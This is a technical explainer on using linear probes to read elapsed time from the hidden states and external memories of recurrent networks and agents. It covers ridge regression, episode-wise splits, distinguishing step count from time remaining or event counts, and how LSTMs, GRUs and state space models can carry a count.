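# Linear probes for elapsed time in recurrent networks and agents with memory

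## Recurrent state, external memory and linear probes

A recurrent neural network processes a sequence one step at a time and carries a vector, called the hidden state, from each step to the next. The network's inputs seldom include a clock, but a weighted sum of the hidden state's entries often comes close to the number of steps since the sequence began. A linear probe for elapsed time is a linear model that researchers fit to find such a sum. It predicts the step count from the hidden state of a trained network, and fitting it leaves the network unchanged.

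Reveron-Fonseca (2026), in *Memory or a Clock?*, trained a small agent to pick up a red ball in XLand-MiniGrid, a family of simulated grid worlds. At each step the agent receives only a 5×5 crop of the grid in front of it, with no map, statement of the goal or clock. A linear regression on the 32 numbers in the agent's state predicts the current step with an R² of 0.84, averaged over 20 training runs, on maps not used to fit the regression. An R² of 1 is perfect, and 0 is no better than always predicting the mean. The same regression on the crop alone does worse than predicting the mean, so the information must come from what the agent carries forward between steps.

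### How a recurrent network updates its state

Every recurrent network fits one formula,

$$h_t = F(h_{t-1}, x_t),$$

where $x_t$ is the input at step $t$ and $h_t$ the hidden state after it. The starting state $h_0$ is usually all zeros. $F$ is the same function with the same weights at every step, and $t$ is not among its arguments. If the state at step 50 differs from the state at step 10, that is only because $F$ has run forty more times, on whatever inputs arrived in between.

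Architectures differ in their choice of $F$. The traditional tanh network computes $h_t = \tanh(Ux_t + Wh_{t-1} + b)$, where $U$ and $W$ are weight matrices and $b$ is a vector of constants. It overwrites the whole state at every step with new values between −1 and 1.

The long short-term memory network, or LSTM, carries two vectors: the output $h_t$ and a cell state $c_t$. In the version that Tixier (2017), in *Notes on Deep Learning for NLP*, sets out, one step consists of six computations:

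$$f_t = \sigma(U_f x_t + W_f h_{t-1} + b_f)$$
$$i_t = \sigma(U_i x_t + W_i h_{t-1} + b_i)$$
$$o_t = \sigma(U_o x_t + W_o h_{t-1} + b_o)$$
$$\tilde c_t = \tanh(U_c x_t + W_c h_{t-1} + b_c)$$
$$c_t = f_t \odot c_{t-1} + i_t \odot \tilde c_t$$
$$h_t = o_t \odot \tanh(c_t)$$

The symbol $\odot$ means multiplication entry by entry, and $\sigma$ is the sigmoid function, which maps any number to one between 0 and 1. The vectors $f_t$, $i_t$ and $o_t$ therefore act as gates, each passing on some fraction of whatever it multiplies. The forget gate $f_t$ sets how much of the old cell state the network keeps. The input gate $i_t$ sets how much of the candidate $\tilde c_t$ it adds. The output gate $o_t$ sets how much of the result appears in $h_t$, which goes to the other layers and, at the next step, back to the gates. A unit (one coordinate of the state) holds its value while its forget gate stays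 at 1 and its input gate at 0. If the forget gate stays at 1 and a constant amount comes in at each step, the unit's value changes by that amount each time, so it counts steps.

Greff, Srivastava and colleagues (2015) recount in *LSTM* that the original design of the 1990s had only input and output gates. The forget gate came later, as did the "peephole" connections from the cell state to the gates, which Gers and Schmidhuber added because they thought precise timing required them. Tixier's equations leave the peepholes out, as many implementations do. Greff and colleagues compared eight variants over 5,400 runs on speech, handwriting and music, and found that the forget gate and the final tanh mattered most.

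The final tanh keeps every entry of $h_t$ between −1 and 1, while the cell state has no fixed range. Cell values of 3 and 4 become 0.995 and 0.999 after the tanh, so a count that is easy to read from $c_t$ can be nearly constant in $h_t$. Strictly, the hidden state of an LSTM is the pair of vectors, since $F$ uses both, but a probe can read either or both. Reveron-Fonseca's probe reads the output $h_t$.

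The gated recurrent unit, or GRU, has no separate cell state. Chung, Gulcehre and colleagues (2014), in *Empirical Evaluation of Gated Recurrent Neural Networks on Sequence Modeling*, write its update as $h_t = (1 - z_t) \odot h_{t-1} + z_t \odot \tilde h_t$, a weighted average of the old state and a new candidate, where the update gate $z_t$ sets the weights. Tixier swaps the roles of $z_t$ and $1 - z_t$, so interpreting a GRU's gate values requires knowing which convention it uses. Because the candidate is the output of a tanh, the state of a GRU that starts at zero stays between −1 and 1.

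A linear state space model updates its state linearly, $h_t = Ah_{t-1} + Bx_t$, with nonlinear layers before or after this step. The Linear Recurrent Unit of *Resurrecting Recurrent Neural Networks for Long Sequences* (2023) is one such model. Its $A$ is diagonal, so each coordinate of the state evolves separately. *Why Linear Recurrent Memory Works in Partially Observable Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes some newer versions in which the transition depends on the input.

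### Memory outside the recurrent state

A recurrent network has to fit everything it keeps of the past into a state of fixed size. A memory-augmented model also stores past observations, or vectors computed from them, outside the recurrent state and reads them back later, usually by attention. The model compares a query, computed from the present situation, with every stored vector, turns the resulting scores into positive weights that sum to 1, and takes the weighted sum of the stored vectors.

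The choice of what to store affects how the memory reflects elapsed time. *Is Your Robot's Memory Just a Clock?* (Zhang and An, 2026) studies robot policies that turn camera images and a written instruction into movements. The main policy keeps 32 frames, spaced evenly over the episode so far. Slot $j$ (from 0 to 31) holds frame $\lfloor jt/31 \rfloor$, where $t$ is the number of the newest frame. Frames in neighbouring slots are therefore 10 steps apart after 310 steps and 20 apart after 620. The policy also stamps each frame with an encoding of its time step, so its memory contains an explicit clock, unlike the state of the XLand-MiniGrid agent. Another policy in the paper, LTM-π, appends one vector for every pair of consecutive frames. It has no time stamps, but the number of stored vectors grows with time.

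A probe works on an external memory much as it does on a recurrent state, but the researcher must first choose how to turn the memory into one fixed-length vector. Zhang and An pass the frames through the policy's own memory encoder, average the result within each slot, compress each slot to 32 numbers and concatenate them in order. This gives 1,024 numbers per time step, compared with 32 for Reveron-Fonseca's agent.

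### Fitting and scoring the probe

Researchers freeze the network's weights, run the network for many episodes, and record the state and step number at each step as a pair $(h_n, t_n)$. They then rescale each coordinate of the state to mean 0 and standard deviation 1, so that units with a wide range do not dominate, and look for weights $w$ and a constant $b$ such that $\hat t = w^\top h + b$ is close to $t$.

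Ridge regression is the standard choice. It minimises

$$\sum_{n=1}^{N} (t_n - w^\top h_n - b)^2 + \lambda \lVert w \rVert^2 .$$

The first term is the squared error and the second a penalty on large weights, whose strength $\lambda$ the researcher sets (Reveron-Fonseca uses $\lambda = 1$). The minimum has a closed form. If $H$ is the matrix whose rows are the rescaled states and $\mathbf{t}$ the column of step numbers, then

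$$w = (H^\top H + \lambda I)^{-1} H^\top (\mathbf{t} - \bar t), \qquad b = \bar t ,$$

where $\bar t$ is the mean step number and $I$ the identity matrix. The penalty is there because units in a trained network tend to move together. Given two units that are almost copies of each other, plain least squares may settle on weights such as 500 and −499, which amplify whatever tiny differences the training episodes happened to contain. The penalty makes such solutions expensive.

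The score is

$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\sum_n (t_n - \hat t_n)^2}{\sum_n (t_n - \bar t)^2},$$

computed on pairs that the fit did not use. On such held-out pairs it can fall below zero, which means that the predictions are worse than the constant answer $\bar t$. Some papers report the same quantity under another name: the "decodability" in *Interruption-Aware Recurrent Reinforcement Learning for UAS Navigation Under Temporary Overrides* (2026), which concerns a drone-navigation agent, is 1 minus the mean squared error on a standardised target. It coincides with R² as long as the target has a variance of 1 on the data that the researchers score.

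R² depends on episode length as well as on the probe's error in steps, because its denominator is the variance of the step numbers. If all episodes run for 100 steps, the step numbers have a standard deviation of about 28.9, and an R² of 0.84 corresponds to a typical error of about 11.5 steps. In 40-step episodes, the same error would give an R² of roughly zero. R² values from tasks with different episode lengths are therefore hard to compare unless the errors in steps are also reported.

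Instead of predicting the step number, a probe can predict which stretch of the episode the state comes from. For this version researchers cut time into bins, say ten of ten steps each, and fit a linear classifier. It computes one weighted sum per bin and converts the sums into probabilities with the softmax function:

$$p(k \mid h) = \frac{\exp(w_k^\top h + b_k)}{\sum_j \exp(w_j^\top h + b_j)} .$$

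The probe is trained to minimise the log loss, which is the average of $-\log p$, where $p$ is the probability the probe assigns to the correct bin. Its score is the share of held-out steps it places in the correct bin. With ten equally common bins, random guessing would score about 10%.

The regression and the classifier can give different results. The regression does well only if the state's projection onto some direction grows steadily with time. For the classifier, it is enough that each bin has a direction in which its states lie farthest out. Suppose two units trace exactly one lap of a circle during an episode. The best linear regression on those units reaches an R² of only 0.61, because the state ends up back near where it started. A linear classifier with ten bins gets every step right, because each arc of the circle lies farthest out in its own direction. However, the classifier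 ignores the order of the bins, so a miss by one bin lowers accuracy as much as a miss by nine.

### Why the test needs whole episodes

Shuffling all the pairs and setting a fifth of them aside is a mistake when probing for time, because the state at step 57 of an episode is usually close to the states at steps 56 and 58. In *Reverse engineering recurrent networks for sentiment classification reveals line attractor dynamics*, Maheswaranathan, Williams and colleagues (2019) measured how far the state moves per step, relative to its length, in networks trained to tell positive reviews from negative ones. Without input, the movement shrank towards zero within a few steps, and it was often small from the start. Those networks were not tracking time and were measured without input, so the result does not carry over to an agent walking through a maze. But states change slowly from step to step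 often enough that a shuffled split amounts to testing on near-copies of the training data.

For example, an agent might spend steps 40 to 60 of one episode in front of a blue door that appears in no other episode. After a shuffle, most of those steps are in the training set, so the probe can learn to predict "about step 50" from whatever in the state responds to blue doors. This rule also fits the held-out steps from the same stretch, although it is useless in any other episode.

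Researchers split the data by episode, putting all of an episode's steps in either the fitting set or the test set. With few episodes they use cross-validation, dividing the episodes into, say, five groups, fitting on four, testing on the fifth, and rotating until each group has been the test set. Zhang and An cross-validate this way and keep only every tenth step. The drone study fits its probes on 250 random seeds and tests them on 250 others. Reveron-Fonseca splits by map instead, because each of the 32 maps is played twice and both episodes on a map share the same walls and objects. A split by episode could put one of them in the fitting set and the other in the test set.

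How much a careless split inflates the score depends on the number of features relative to the number of episodes. A probe with 1,024 weights can memorise far more of the oddities of particular episodes than one with 32. For one of their tasks, Zhang and An have 4,776 samples for 1,024 weights, but the samples come from only 100 demonstrations, so the effective sample size for judging whether the probe generalises is closer to 100.

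### Readable, learned, used

A good score on held-out episodes shows that a linear probe can recover elapsed time from the state, but not that training put it there. A state that mixes in new inputs at every step drifts, and drift alone can make early steps distinguishable from late ones. Fitting the same probe to the same network at its initial weights shows how much of the score is due to training. For the XLand-MiniGrid agent, this baseline is already 0.52, so a good part of the trained agent's 0.84 comes from the architecture rather than training.

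The score also doesn't show that the network uses the time to choose its outputs. Zhang and An make this point about their own probes, as does Reveron-Fonseca. The weights $w$ belong to the probe, and the network layers that read the state may give the direction $w$ no weight. Testing whether the network uses the time requires intervening on the state, the memory or a time input and checking whether behaviour changes in the way that reliance on time would predict.

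An untrained network may have a clock that a linear probe can read but that nothing depends on. A network may also depend on a clock that a linear regression reads badly. In the example of the two units going round a circle, a later layer that computes the angle would recover the exact time.

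## Step count, time since an event, time remaining and progress

A probe fitted to step numbers can score well on a state that holds some other quantity, provided that quantity rises and falls with the step number in the data. Suppose a robot has to move a cube three times and then press a button. It updates its state ten times a second, a start signal comes at step 20, and the episode ends at step 300. At step 120 it has finished one move. Six different quantities could then count as "time":

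| Quantity | Notation | Value at step 120 |
|---|---|---|
| Step count | $t$ | 120 |
| Time since an event (the start signal) | $t - t_0$ | 100 |
| Time remaining | $T - t$ | 180 |
| Fraction done | $t/T$ | 0.4 |
| Number of events so far (moves finished) | $n_t$ | 1 |
| Clock time | $s_t$ | 12 seconds |

Here $t_0$ is the step at which the event happened and $T$ is the last step of the episode. Time remaining and fraction done both depend on $T$, so if $T$ depends on what the agent does next, no readout of the present state can give them exactly. The fraction $t/T$ is also only a rough guide to progress. In the example, 40% of the time has passed but only a third of the moves are finished.

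### Steps and seconds

The update $h_t = F(h_{t-1}, x_t)$ does not explicitly include clock time. If $\Delta_k$ is the time between updates $k-1$ and $k$, the clock time is $s_t = \Delta_1 + \dots + \Delta_t$, and the network has no information about the $\Delta_k$ unless its inputs reveal them. When updates are separated by a constant interval $\Delta$, $s_t = \Delta t$, so step count and clock time differ only in units. In *Interval timing in deep reinforcement learning agents*, Deverett, Faulkner and colleagues (2019) trained agents to watch two flashes on a screen and then wait for the same length of time that had separated them. The intervals ran from 10 to 100 frames, which is 167 to 1,667 milliseconds at 60 frames per second. At 30 frames per second, the same frames would last twice as long, but the recurrent updates would be unchanged.

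When updates are irregular, designers can give a model the elapsed time directly. *ChronoState* (2026) describes a language model that receives it as a number injected into its activations rather than as text. A probe that recovers elapsed time from such a model may be recovering only that input.

Even with regular updates, a gated network may count the non-blank elements of its input instead of its updates, and its architecture alone does not determine which. Tallec and Ollivier (2018), in *Can recurrent neural networks warp time?*, point out that a few blank inputs between the elements of a sequence can make a task impossible for an ordinary tanh network to learn, because each blank causes another full update of the state. They show that a learned gate, which works like the update gate of a GRU, removes most of the problem. When the gate is close to 0 on blanks, the state hardly changes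 until the next real element arrives.

### One state, several targets

Suppose a state encodes only the step count $t$, and a linear probe can read it perfectly. If every episode lasts 30 steps, time remaining is $30 - t$, so negating the probe's output and adding 30 predicts it with an R² of 1. The fraction done, clock time at a regular frame rate, and the time since an event that always comes at the same step are also linear functions of $t$, so linear probes cannot distinguish these quantities on such data.

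Now mix equal numbers of 10-step and 30-step episodes and pool the steps. Each pair of episodes contributes 40 steps. Write $r = T - t$, with $t$ running from 1 to $T$. The means are

$$\bar t = \frac{55 + 465}{40} = 13, \qquad \bar r = \frac{45 + 435}{40} = 12,$$

and the variances

$$\mathrm{Var}(t) = \frac{385 + 9455}{40} - 13^2 = 77, \qquad \mathrm{Var}(r) = \frac{285 + 8555}{40} - 12^2 = 77 .$$

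The covariance follows from $t + r = T$. Ten of the 40 steps have $T = 10$ and thirty have $T = 30$, so $\mathrm{Var}(T) = 700 - 25^2 = 75$, and

$$\mathrm{Cov}(t, r) = \frac{75 - 77 - 77}{2} = -39.5 .$$

For a linear regression on one predictor, R² is the squared correlation:

$$R^2 = \frac{39.5^2}{77 \times 77} \approx 0.26 .$$

The score drops because at step 5 there may be 5 steps left or 25, and the state does not distinguish the two cases. A nonlinear probe would not help much. For the first ten steps its best prediction is $20 - t$, which is always off by 10. After that its predictions are exact, which gives an overall R² of $1 - 50/77$, or 0.35. A linear probe predicts the fraction done better, with an R² of 0.63.

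Conversely, a probe for the step count would reach an R² of 0.26 on a state that encodes only time remaining, so a modest score for one quantity can arise because the state encodes another.

"Time remaining" is ambiguous when an agent can finish early. In the XLand-MiniGrid task, Reveron-Fonseca cuts episodes off at 32 steps, but they last 9.5 steps on average because picking up the ball ends them. The step count $t$ determines the time until the cut-off, $32 - t$, but the time until the actual end also depends on when the agent picks up the ball.

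Event counts have the same problem. In the robot demonstrations that Zhang and An study, elapsed time alone predicts the number of finished repetitions with 89% accuracy on one task and 80% on the other. A probe for repetitions fitted to those demonstrations could therefore score well by decoding only elapsed time.

### Why time limits make the step part of the situation

In reinforcement learning an agent learns to maximise its return, the sum of its future rewards. A discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1 usually makes later rewards count for less. With a time limit $T$, the return from step $t$ is

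$$G_{t:T} = \sum_{k=1}^{T-t} \gamma^{k-1} R_{t+k} .$$

The sum has $T - t$ terms, so the same position in the same environment has a higher value early in an episode than late. If an agent receives a reward of 1 at every step, the value is $(1 - \gamma^{T-t})/(1-\gamma)$. With $\gamma = 0.99$, the value is 63.4 with 100 steps left and 9.6 with 10 left. Without discounting, it is $T - t$.

Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues (2017), in *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning*, argue that the remaining time is part of the environment's state, like walls and objects. An agent without this information can't distinguish situations that differ only in the time left, so it learns one average value for all of them. On a pendulum-balancing task with a limit of 1,000 steps, their agent that received the remaining time as an input learned a value that declined over the episode, while the ordinary agent learned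 a constant value.

Their simplest example is a game with two positions. The agent starts in A, where it can stay for no reward or jump to B for a reward of 1. B has no exit and gives a reward of −1 at every further step. The total reward is 1 for jumping with one step left, 0 with two left and −8 with ten left, so the best policy is to jump only at the last step. An agent that cannot tell the steps apart does best by never jumping.

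Knowing the time can help even where the best policy doesn't depend on it. In a small grid world with three-step episodes, the best action depends only on position. The agent should walk to the nearest goal if it is within reach and otherwise stay put. An agent that wasn't given the time still learned to set off for goals it could not reach, because during training it had updated each cell's value partly from neighbouring cells, even when no time was left to move.

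Pardo and colleagues add the remaining time to the agent's input, and suggest that in robotics real clock time could replace steps. They also observe that if the time limit $T$ never varies, the elapsed time $t$ is enough, and the agent could measure it by itself. A fixed limit thus makes $t$ and $T - t$ interchangeable for both the agent and the probe, so a recurrent agent that needs the time remaining only has to count elapsed steps.

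Rewards can make time matter even without a time limit. A single reward of 1 that arrives $k$ steps from now is worth $\gamma^{k-1}$, so when the timing of a reward is predictable, its current value depends on how many steps away it is. In the XLand-MiniGrid task, the reward itself shrinks with the step count $t$, as $1 - 0.9t/32$. Picking up the ball earns 0.86 at step 5 and 0.16 at step 30.

The argument is weaker in some settings. Pardo and colleagues note that agents manage well without the time when the limit is so long that they seldom reach it, when a strong discount makes the distant future negligible, or when something they observe, such as the distance covered, already tracks the time. When a limit exists only to vary the agent's starting positions in training, Pardo and colleagues recommend adding the estimated value of the last state to the return at the cut-off, as if the episode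 continued, so that the cut-off doesn't lower the values of earlier states. Reveron-Fonseca trains the XLand-MiniGrid agent this way, so the shrinking reward is the clearer reason for the agent to track time, although Reveron-Fonseca did not test a reward that doesn't depend on time.

Other tasks require different quantities. The agents of Deverett and colleagues need the time since the first flash, the robot with the cube needs the number of moves, and a network that generates text must determine when to stop.

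### Designs that separate the quantities

Researchers can distinguish steps done from steps remaining by varying the length of episodes. In *Halting in Recurrent Sequence Models*, Dräger (2026) has networks copy a sequence two, three or four times and finds that states with the same number of output steps left lie close together, regardless of the total number of output steps.

Varying the lengths can also reveal that a network switches from one quantity to another. Bi and Zhou (2019), in *Understanding the computation of time using neural network models*, trained networks of 256 units on a task with three stages. The network receives two pulses between 600 and 1,200 milliseconds apart, holds the interval in memory through a delay of variable length, and has to act when the same interval has passed after a "go" cue. Between the two pulses, the network's state followed almost the same path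 whatever the interval, because the input gives no advance sign of when the second pulse will come. The state's position on the path therefore gives the time since the first pulse.

After the "go" cue, the path stretched or shrank with the interval. Bi and Zhou found a subspace with about 40% of the variance in which this stretching accounted for 98% of the variation. The state in this subspace was nearly the same halfway through a short interval as halfway through a long one, so it tracked the fraction of the interval that had passed. A single "time" probe fitted to whole trials would mix these two codes.

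When the starting point $t_0$ varies, the step count $t$ no longer determines the time since the event, $t - t_0$. In Deverett and colleagues' task, an episode contains up to 50 trials, each with its own first flash, so the number of frames since the episode began is only weakly related to the number since the flash. Their recurrent agent also reproduced intervals absent from training, so it had not just memorised a list of ten durations.

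Varying the timing in training can change what a network learns. On tasks that did not require timing, Bi and Zhou found that time accounted for more of the variance in networks trained with a fixed delay than in networks trained with a variable one. They attribute this to anticipation, since a network can prepare for the end of a delay only when its length is fixed. Researchers who want to know what an existing network tracks should therefore vary the timing when they test it rather than retrain it with varied delays, which may weaken the signal they want to explain.

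The variation also has to be large enough. *Flexible coding of time or distance in hippocampal cells* draws on an experiment designed to distinguish cells that encode time from cells that encode distance. Rats ran on a treadmill for either a fixed time or a fixed distance, at a speed chosen at random for each run between 35 and 49 cm/s. If the speeds are spread evenly over that range, elapsed time still predicts distance with an R² of about 0.96 in runs of fixed duration, so a score pooled across runs would barely separate the two. Comparing slow and fast runs separates them more clearly. A cell that always fires at 210 cm fires after 6 seconds at the lowest speed and after 4.3 seconds at the highest, while a cell that encodes time fires after the same number of seconds at both speeds.

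During a pause, the step count rises but the event count does not, so a pause distinguishes elapsed time from the number of events. Zhang and An call any interval in which nothing relevant to the task changes a null event, and they insert null events into robot episodes to test whether a policy follows elapsed time or the number of events.

### Past the trained length

Tests on sequences longer than any in training show whether a network's method of tracking position still works beyond that range. A counter that adds the same amount at every step could keep working, but a network that has only learned to tell the first 15 positions apart has not learned a value for the sixteenth.

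Newman, Hewitt and colleagues (2020), in *The EOS Decision and Length Extrapolation*, trained LSTMs on strings of nested brackets, with or without an end-of-string marker. On strings ten times longer than those in training, the networks trained with the marker scored 0.60 to 0.68 at choosing the correct closing bracket, while those trained without it scored 0.86 to 0.98. Plots of the hidden states suggest a reason for the difference. The networks that had to predict the end spread their states out by position in the string, and on long strings the states gathered at the edge of the range seen in training or moved outside it.

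*Recursive Decoding* (Setzler, Howland and Phillips, 2022) reports a similar pattern in a baseline model that turns commands such as "walk to the red circle" into a list of actions on a grid. The model reads the command and the initial grid once, and an LSTM decoder produces the whole list, one action per step. Training examples needed at most 15 actions, and test examples needed more. The model got 2.10% of the test lists exactly right. Its answers had the correct overall structure in 72% of cases, and most errors came from producing too few actions, such as two "walk" steps instead of three.

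Recursive decoding updates the grid after each action, and the model reads it again before choosing the next one. With this change, the score rose to 84.42%. The updated grid shows the agent's current position, so the model no longer has to work it out from its own past outputs.

Setzler and colleagues then compared the decoders' 100-number hidden states. In a plot of the two directions with the most variance, the baseline's states formed tight clusters, one for each time step. Past step 15, they moved into a small region apart from most of the familiar states. With recursive decoding, the states were widely scattered, and late ones overlapped with early ones. A probe trained to predict the time step came within one step of the correct one 99.54% of the time for the baseline and 22.43% of the time for recursive decoding. Setzler and colleagues call the probe a multilayer perceptron, but they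 describe only two linear layers, which would make it a linear probe if there is no nonlinearity between them.

They conclude that encoding the time step is what makes the baseline break down on long outputs. The comparison is consistent with this but doesn't establish it, because recursive decoding both gives the model a current picture of the grid and leaves less information about time in its state. The picture alone might explain the better score. The plots also show only about a third of the variance in the states. And because the decoder produces exactly one action per step, its step count always equals the number of actions so far, which the baseline needs to work out the agent's position. The probe may therefore be detecting the model's record of its own actions rather than time, and separating the two on this task would require a step that produces no action.

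## How a recurrent network can carry a count

A recurrent state can hold elapsed time as a running total, as decaying traces, as units that become active one after another, or as a rotation. Each code fails in a different way, and one network can contain several of them.

### A running total

If an LSTM holds its forget and input gates at 1 and its candidate at a constant $v$, the cell state follows

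$$c_t = c_{t-1} + v, \qquad \text{so} \qquad c_t = vt .$$

Dividing by $v$ gives the step count. However, a gate is the output of a sigmoid and never quite reaches 1. With a forget gate of $f$, the cell loses a fraction $1-f$ of its content at every step:

$$c_t = f c_{t-1} + v = v\,\frac{1 - f^t}{1 - f} .$$

For $f = 0.99$, the cell holds about $63v$ after 100 steps instead of $100v$. It can't exceed $100v$, because at that value the 1% it loses per step equals the $v$ it gains. By step 300 it has reached about $95v$, so all later steps together add only about $5v$. With $f = 0.999$, the cell reaches about $95v$ after 100 steps, and its limit is $1000v$. The sigmoid needs an input of about 4.6 to output 0.99 and about 6.9 to output 0.999, so a modest increase in the weights makes the total much more accurate.

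The amount $v$ is also constant only if the input gate and the candidate don't depend on the network's observations. Otherwise, the total depends partly on those observations. Errors in the additions also accumulate. If each addition has an independent random error with a standard deviation of $0.1v$, the total after 100 steps is typically off by one step.

### Decaying traces

Suppose an event at step 0 sets several units to 1, and unit $k$ then shrinks by a factor $a_k$ at each step. Its value after $t$ steps is $a_k^t$. One such trace falls along a curve, but a weighted sum of traces with different decay rates can come close to a straight line:

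$$t \approx b + \sum_k w_k a_k^t .$$

Take $a_1 = e^{-0.01}$ and $a_2 = e^{-0.02}$, which are about 0.99 and 0.98. Writing $x$ for $a_1^t$ gives $t = -100 \ln x$, and the logarithm has the series

$$-\ln x = (1-x) + \tfrac{1}{2}(1-x)^2 + \tfrac{1}{3}(1-x)^3 + \dots$$

Since $x^2 = a_2^t$, the first two terms need only the two traces:

$$t \approx 150 - 200\,a_1^t + 50\,a_2^t .$$

This sum gives 19.8 at step 20, 47.1 at step 50 and 83.2 at step 100. The first term alone would give 63.2 at step 100, almost the same as the running total with a forget gate of 0.99, which is also a constant minus a decaying trace. A third trace with $a_3 = e^{-0.03}$ raises the estimate at step 100 to 91.6. A regression would do better because it would fit the weights to the whole episode rather than to its beginning.

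Any such sum flattens out once the slowest trace has faded, and the sum with two traces can never exceed 150. The large weights also amplify noise, so an error of 0.01 in the first trace moves the estimate by 2 steps. The traces need an event to start them, and a second event of the same kind adds its own traces, so the state then holds a mixture of two elapsed times.

### A sequence of time cells

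A time cell is a unit that is active mainly around one moment of an interval. In the simplest case, unit $i$ has activity $g_i(t) = 1$ at step $i$ and 0 at every other step. Giving the $i$-th cell weight $i$ then recovers the time exactly:

$$t = \sum_{i=1}^{N} i\, g_i(t) .$$

A recurrent network can produce this sequence with a chain of connections in which each unit activates the next. The number of units limits how much time the chain can cover. A chain of 50 units covers 50 steps, and the sum drops to zero after the last unit has fired. If each unit stays active for several steps, the chain covers more time at a lower resolution.

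Logarithmic spacing greatly reduces the number of cells the sequence needs. If each cell peaks 2.7 times as late as the one before it, eight cells cover the range from 1 to 1,000 steps. A linear probe that weights cell $i$ by $i$ then gives roughly the logarithm of the elapsed time. To give the time itself, the probe has to weight each cell by its peak time, and the errors grow with the time elapsed.

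### Rotation

Two units can carry time as an angle. If each step turns the pair by an angle $\omega$, then

$$h_t = (\cos \omega t,\ \sin \omega t),$$

and the time is the angle divided by $\omega$. After $2\pi/\omega$ steps the pair is back where it started, and the code repeats. Adding pairs that turn at different speeds extends the range, as the hour hand does for the minute hand of a clock. Pairs with periods of 10 and 11 steps repeat jointly only after 110.

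In complex notation the update is $h_t = \lambda h_{t-1}$ with $\lambda = re^{i\omega}$, which is how a diagonal state space model updates each coordinate when there is no input. The modulus $r$ has to stay near 1 because noise makes the angle harder to read as the radius shrinks. At $r = 0.99$, the radius falls to 0.37 of its initial value after 100 steps.

Lu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *State Space Models Naturally Produce Time Cell and Oscillatory Behaviors*, trained agents with such a memory to pick the longest of three stimuli, and the agents reached 88.1% accuracy. During the blank delays between stimuli, the real part of each coordinate traces a cosine wave. A coordinate that crosses the positive real axis in the middle of the delay looks like a time cell, while one that moves from the positive to the negative side looks like a unit ramping steadily down. Lu and colleagues classified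 21.0% of the units as time cells and 61.8% as ramping units, although all the units follow the same equation.

The sequence of time cells existed before training. It came from HiPPO, a scheme for choosing the initial $\lambda$ values so that the state compresses its input history efficiently. Training changed these values by only about 9%. The task did not require an orderly sequence, since networks with random initial values learned it about as well without developing one. The equation also suggests how to tell such units from a true chain. With $r = 1$ and no input, a rotating unit that looks like a time cell would peak again one period later if the delay were long enough.

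### Counter machines

Theorists have studied counting mainly through formal languages, which are sets of strings defined by a rule. The standard example is $a^nb^n$, strings of some number of a's followed by the same number of b's. A machine that reads such a string one symbol at a time has to store the number of a's it has read. A finite-state machine, which has a fixed number of internal states, cannot do this for every $n$.

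A counter machine is a finite-state machine with one or more added counters. *On the Practical Computational Power of Finite Precision RNNs for Language Recognition* (Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav, 2018) defines a simplified version in which each symbol can raise a counter by 1, lower it by 1, reset it or leave it alone, and the machine can check only whether a counter is at zero. To recognize $a^nb^n$, the machine raises one counter on every a and lowers it on every b. It accepts the string if the counter ends at zero and no a has followed a b. Counting elapsed steps is simpler because the counter goes up on every symbol.

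An LSTM can carry out all four operations on one coordinate of its cell state:

| Operation | Forget gate | Input gate | Candidate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Subtract 1 | 1 | 1 | −1 |
| Hold | 1 | 0 | any |
| Reset to 0 | 0 | 0 | any |

Every setting is at one end of its range, so none has to be precise. The gate inputs only have to be far enough from zero.

A GRU has no equivalent, because its update, $h_t = (1-z_t)h_{t-1} + z_t\tilde h_t$, erases part of the old state whenever it adds something new, which keeps the state bounded. If the gate and the candidate are constant, the steps shrink as the state approaches the candidate. With the candidate at 1, a unit can rise from 0 to 1 in equal steps of 0.01 only if $z_t = 0.01/(1 - h_{t-1})$. The gate has to open from 0.01 when the state is 0 to 0.02 when it is 0.5 and 0.1 when it is 0.9. After 100 steps the state reaches 1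 and cannot rise further.

A tanh unit has a similar problem. With the update $h_t = \tanh(h_{t-1} + w)$ and $w = 0.01$, the unit stops rising at about 0.3, where tanh shrinks the sum by as much as $w$ adds. A smaller $w$ lets the unit count more steps but puts the values for neighbouring steps closer together.

Weiss and colleagues conclude from this that LSTMs with finite precision can count without bound, while GRUs and tanh networks cannot. They conclude that networks with ReLU units, which replace negative values with zero and leave positive ones unchanged, can also count this way, because they can keep one rising total for additions and another for subtractions.

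If "finite precision" means a fixed number of bits, every network, including the LSTM, has finitely many states. A counter stored as a standard 32-bit floating-point number no longer increases when 1 is added once it reaches 16,777,216. *On the Computational Power of RNNs* (2019) proves that finite-precision GRUs and finite-precision ReLU networks with one hidden layer are exactly as powerful as finite-state machines. This contradicts the more generous classification of ReLU networks unless their totals may grow with the input.

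Merrill (2019), in *Sequential Neural Networks as Automata*, explicitly lets the number of bits grow with the logarithm of the string's length. He then multiplies all of a network's weights by a number that tends to infinity, so that every sigmoid ends up at 0 or 1 and every tanh at −1 or 1. He counts the values the state can take in this limit. A tanh unit has two possible values and a GRU unit at most three (−1, 0 and 1), however long the string. An LSTM cell unit can gain a new highest and a new lowest value at each step, which gives up to $2n+1$ values after $n$ steps. Tanh networks and GRUs therefore recognise exactly the languages that finite-state machines do. LSTMs recognise at least the languages of the simplified counter machines, and at most those recognisable in one pass with memory proportional to the logarithm of the string's length.

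A bounded state can still hold a clock. An episode of 32 steps needs only 32 distinguishable values, and a unit confined to the range from 0 to 1 can keep them about 0.03 apart. Reveron-Fonseca's probe read the time from a bounded vector, the LSTM's output $h_t$. The theory covers strings of any length, whereas a probe's score covers only episodes of the lengths that the researcher recorded. Weiss and colleagues themselves expect a GRU to learn to count up to some bound encountered in training.

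### Trained networks on counting languages

Well before this theory, researchers were training simple recurrent networks to count. *Counting Ability of Large Language Models and Impact of Tokenization* (2024) cites a 1999 experiment in which only 8 of 50 such networks learned $a^nb^n$ and generalised to longer strings. Those eight networks counted beyond their training range with a bounded state.

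Weiss and colleagues trained LSTMs and GRUs with 10 units to accept strings of the form $a^nb^n$ and reject others, with $n$ up to 100. The LSTM judged $a^nb^n$ correctly up to $n = 256$. Beyond that, it rejected the correct string and accepted the one with an extra b. The GRU began to accept strings with an extra b at $n = 39$, within its training range. On 1,000 random test strings, the LSTM was right every time and the GRU 87.0% of the time. Plots of the LSTM's cell state on a string of 1,000 a's and 1,000 b's show clear counting coordinates, which rise and fall in nearly straight lines. The GRU's state has no such clear pattern.

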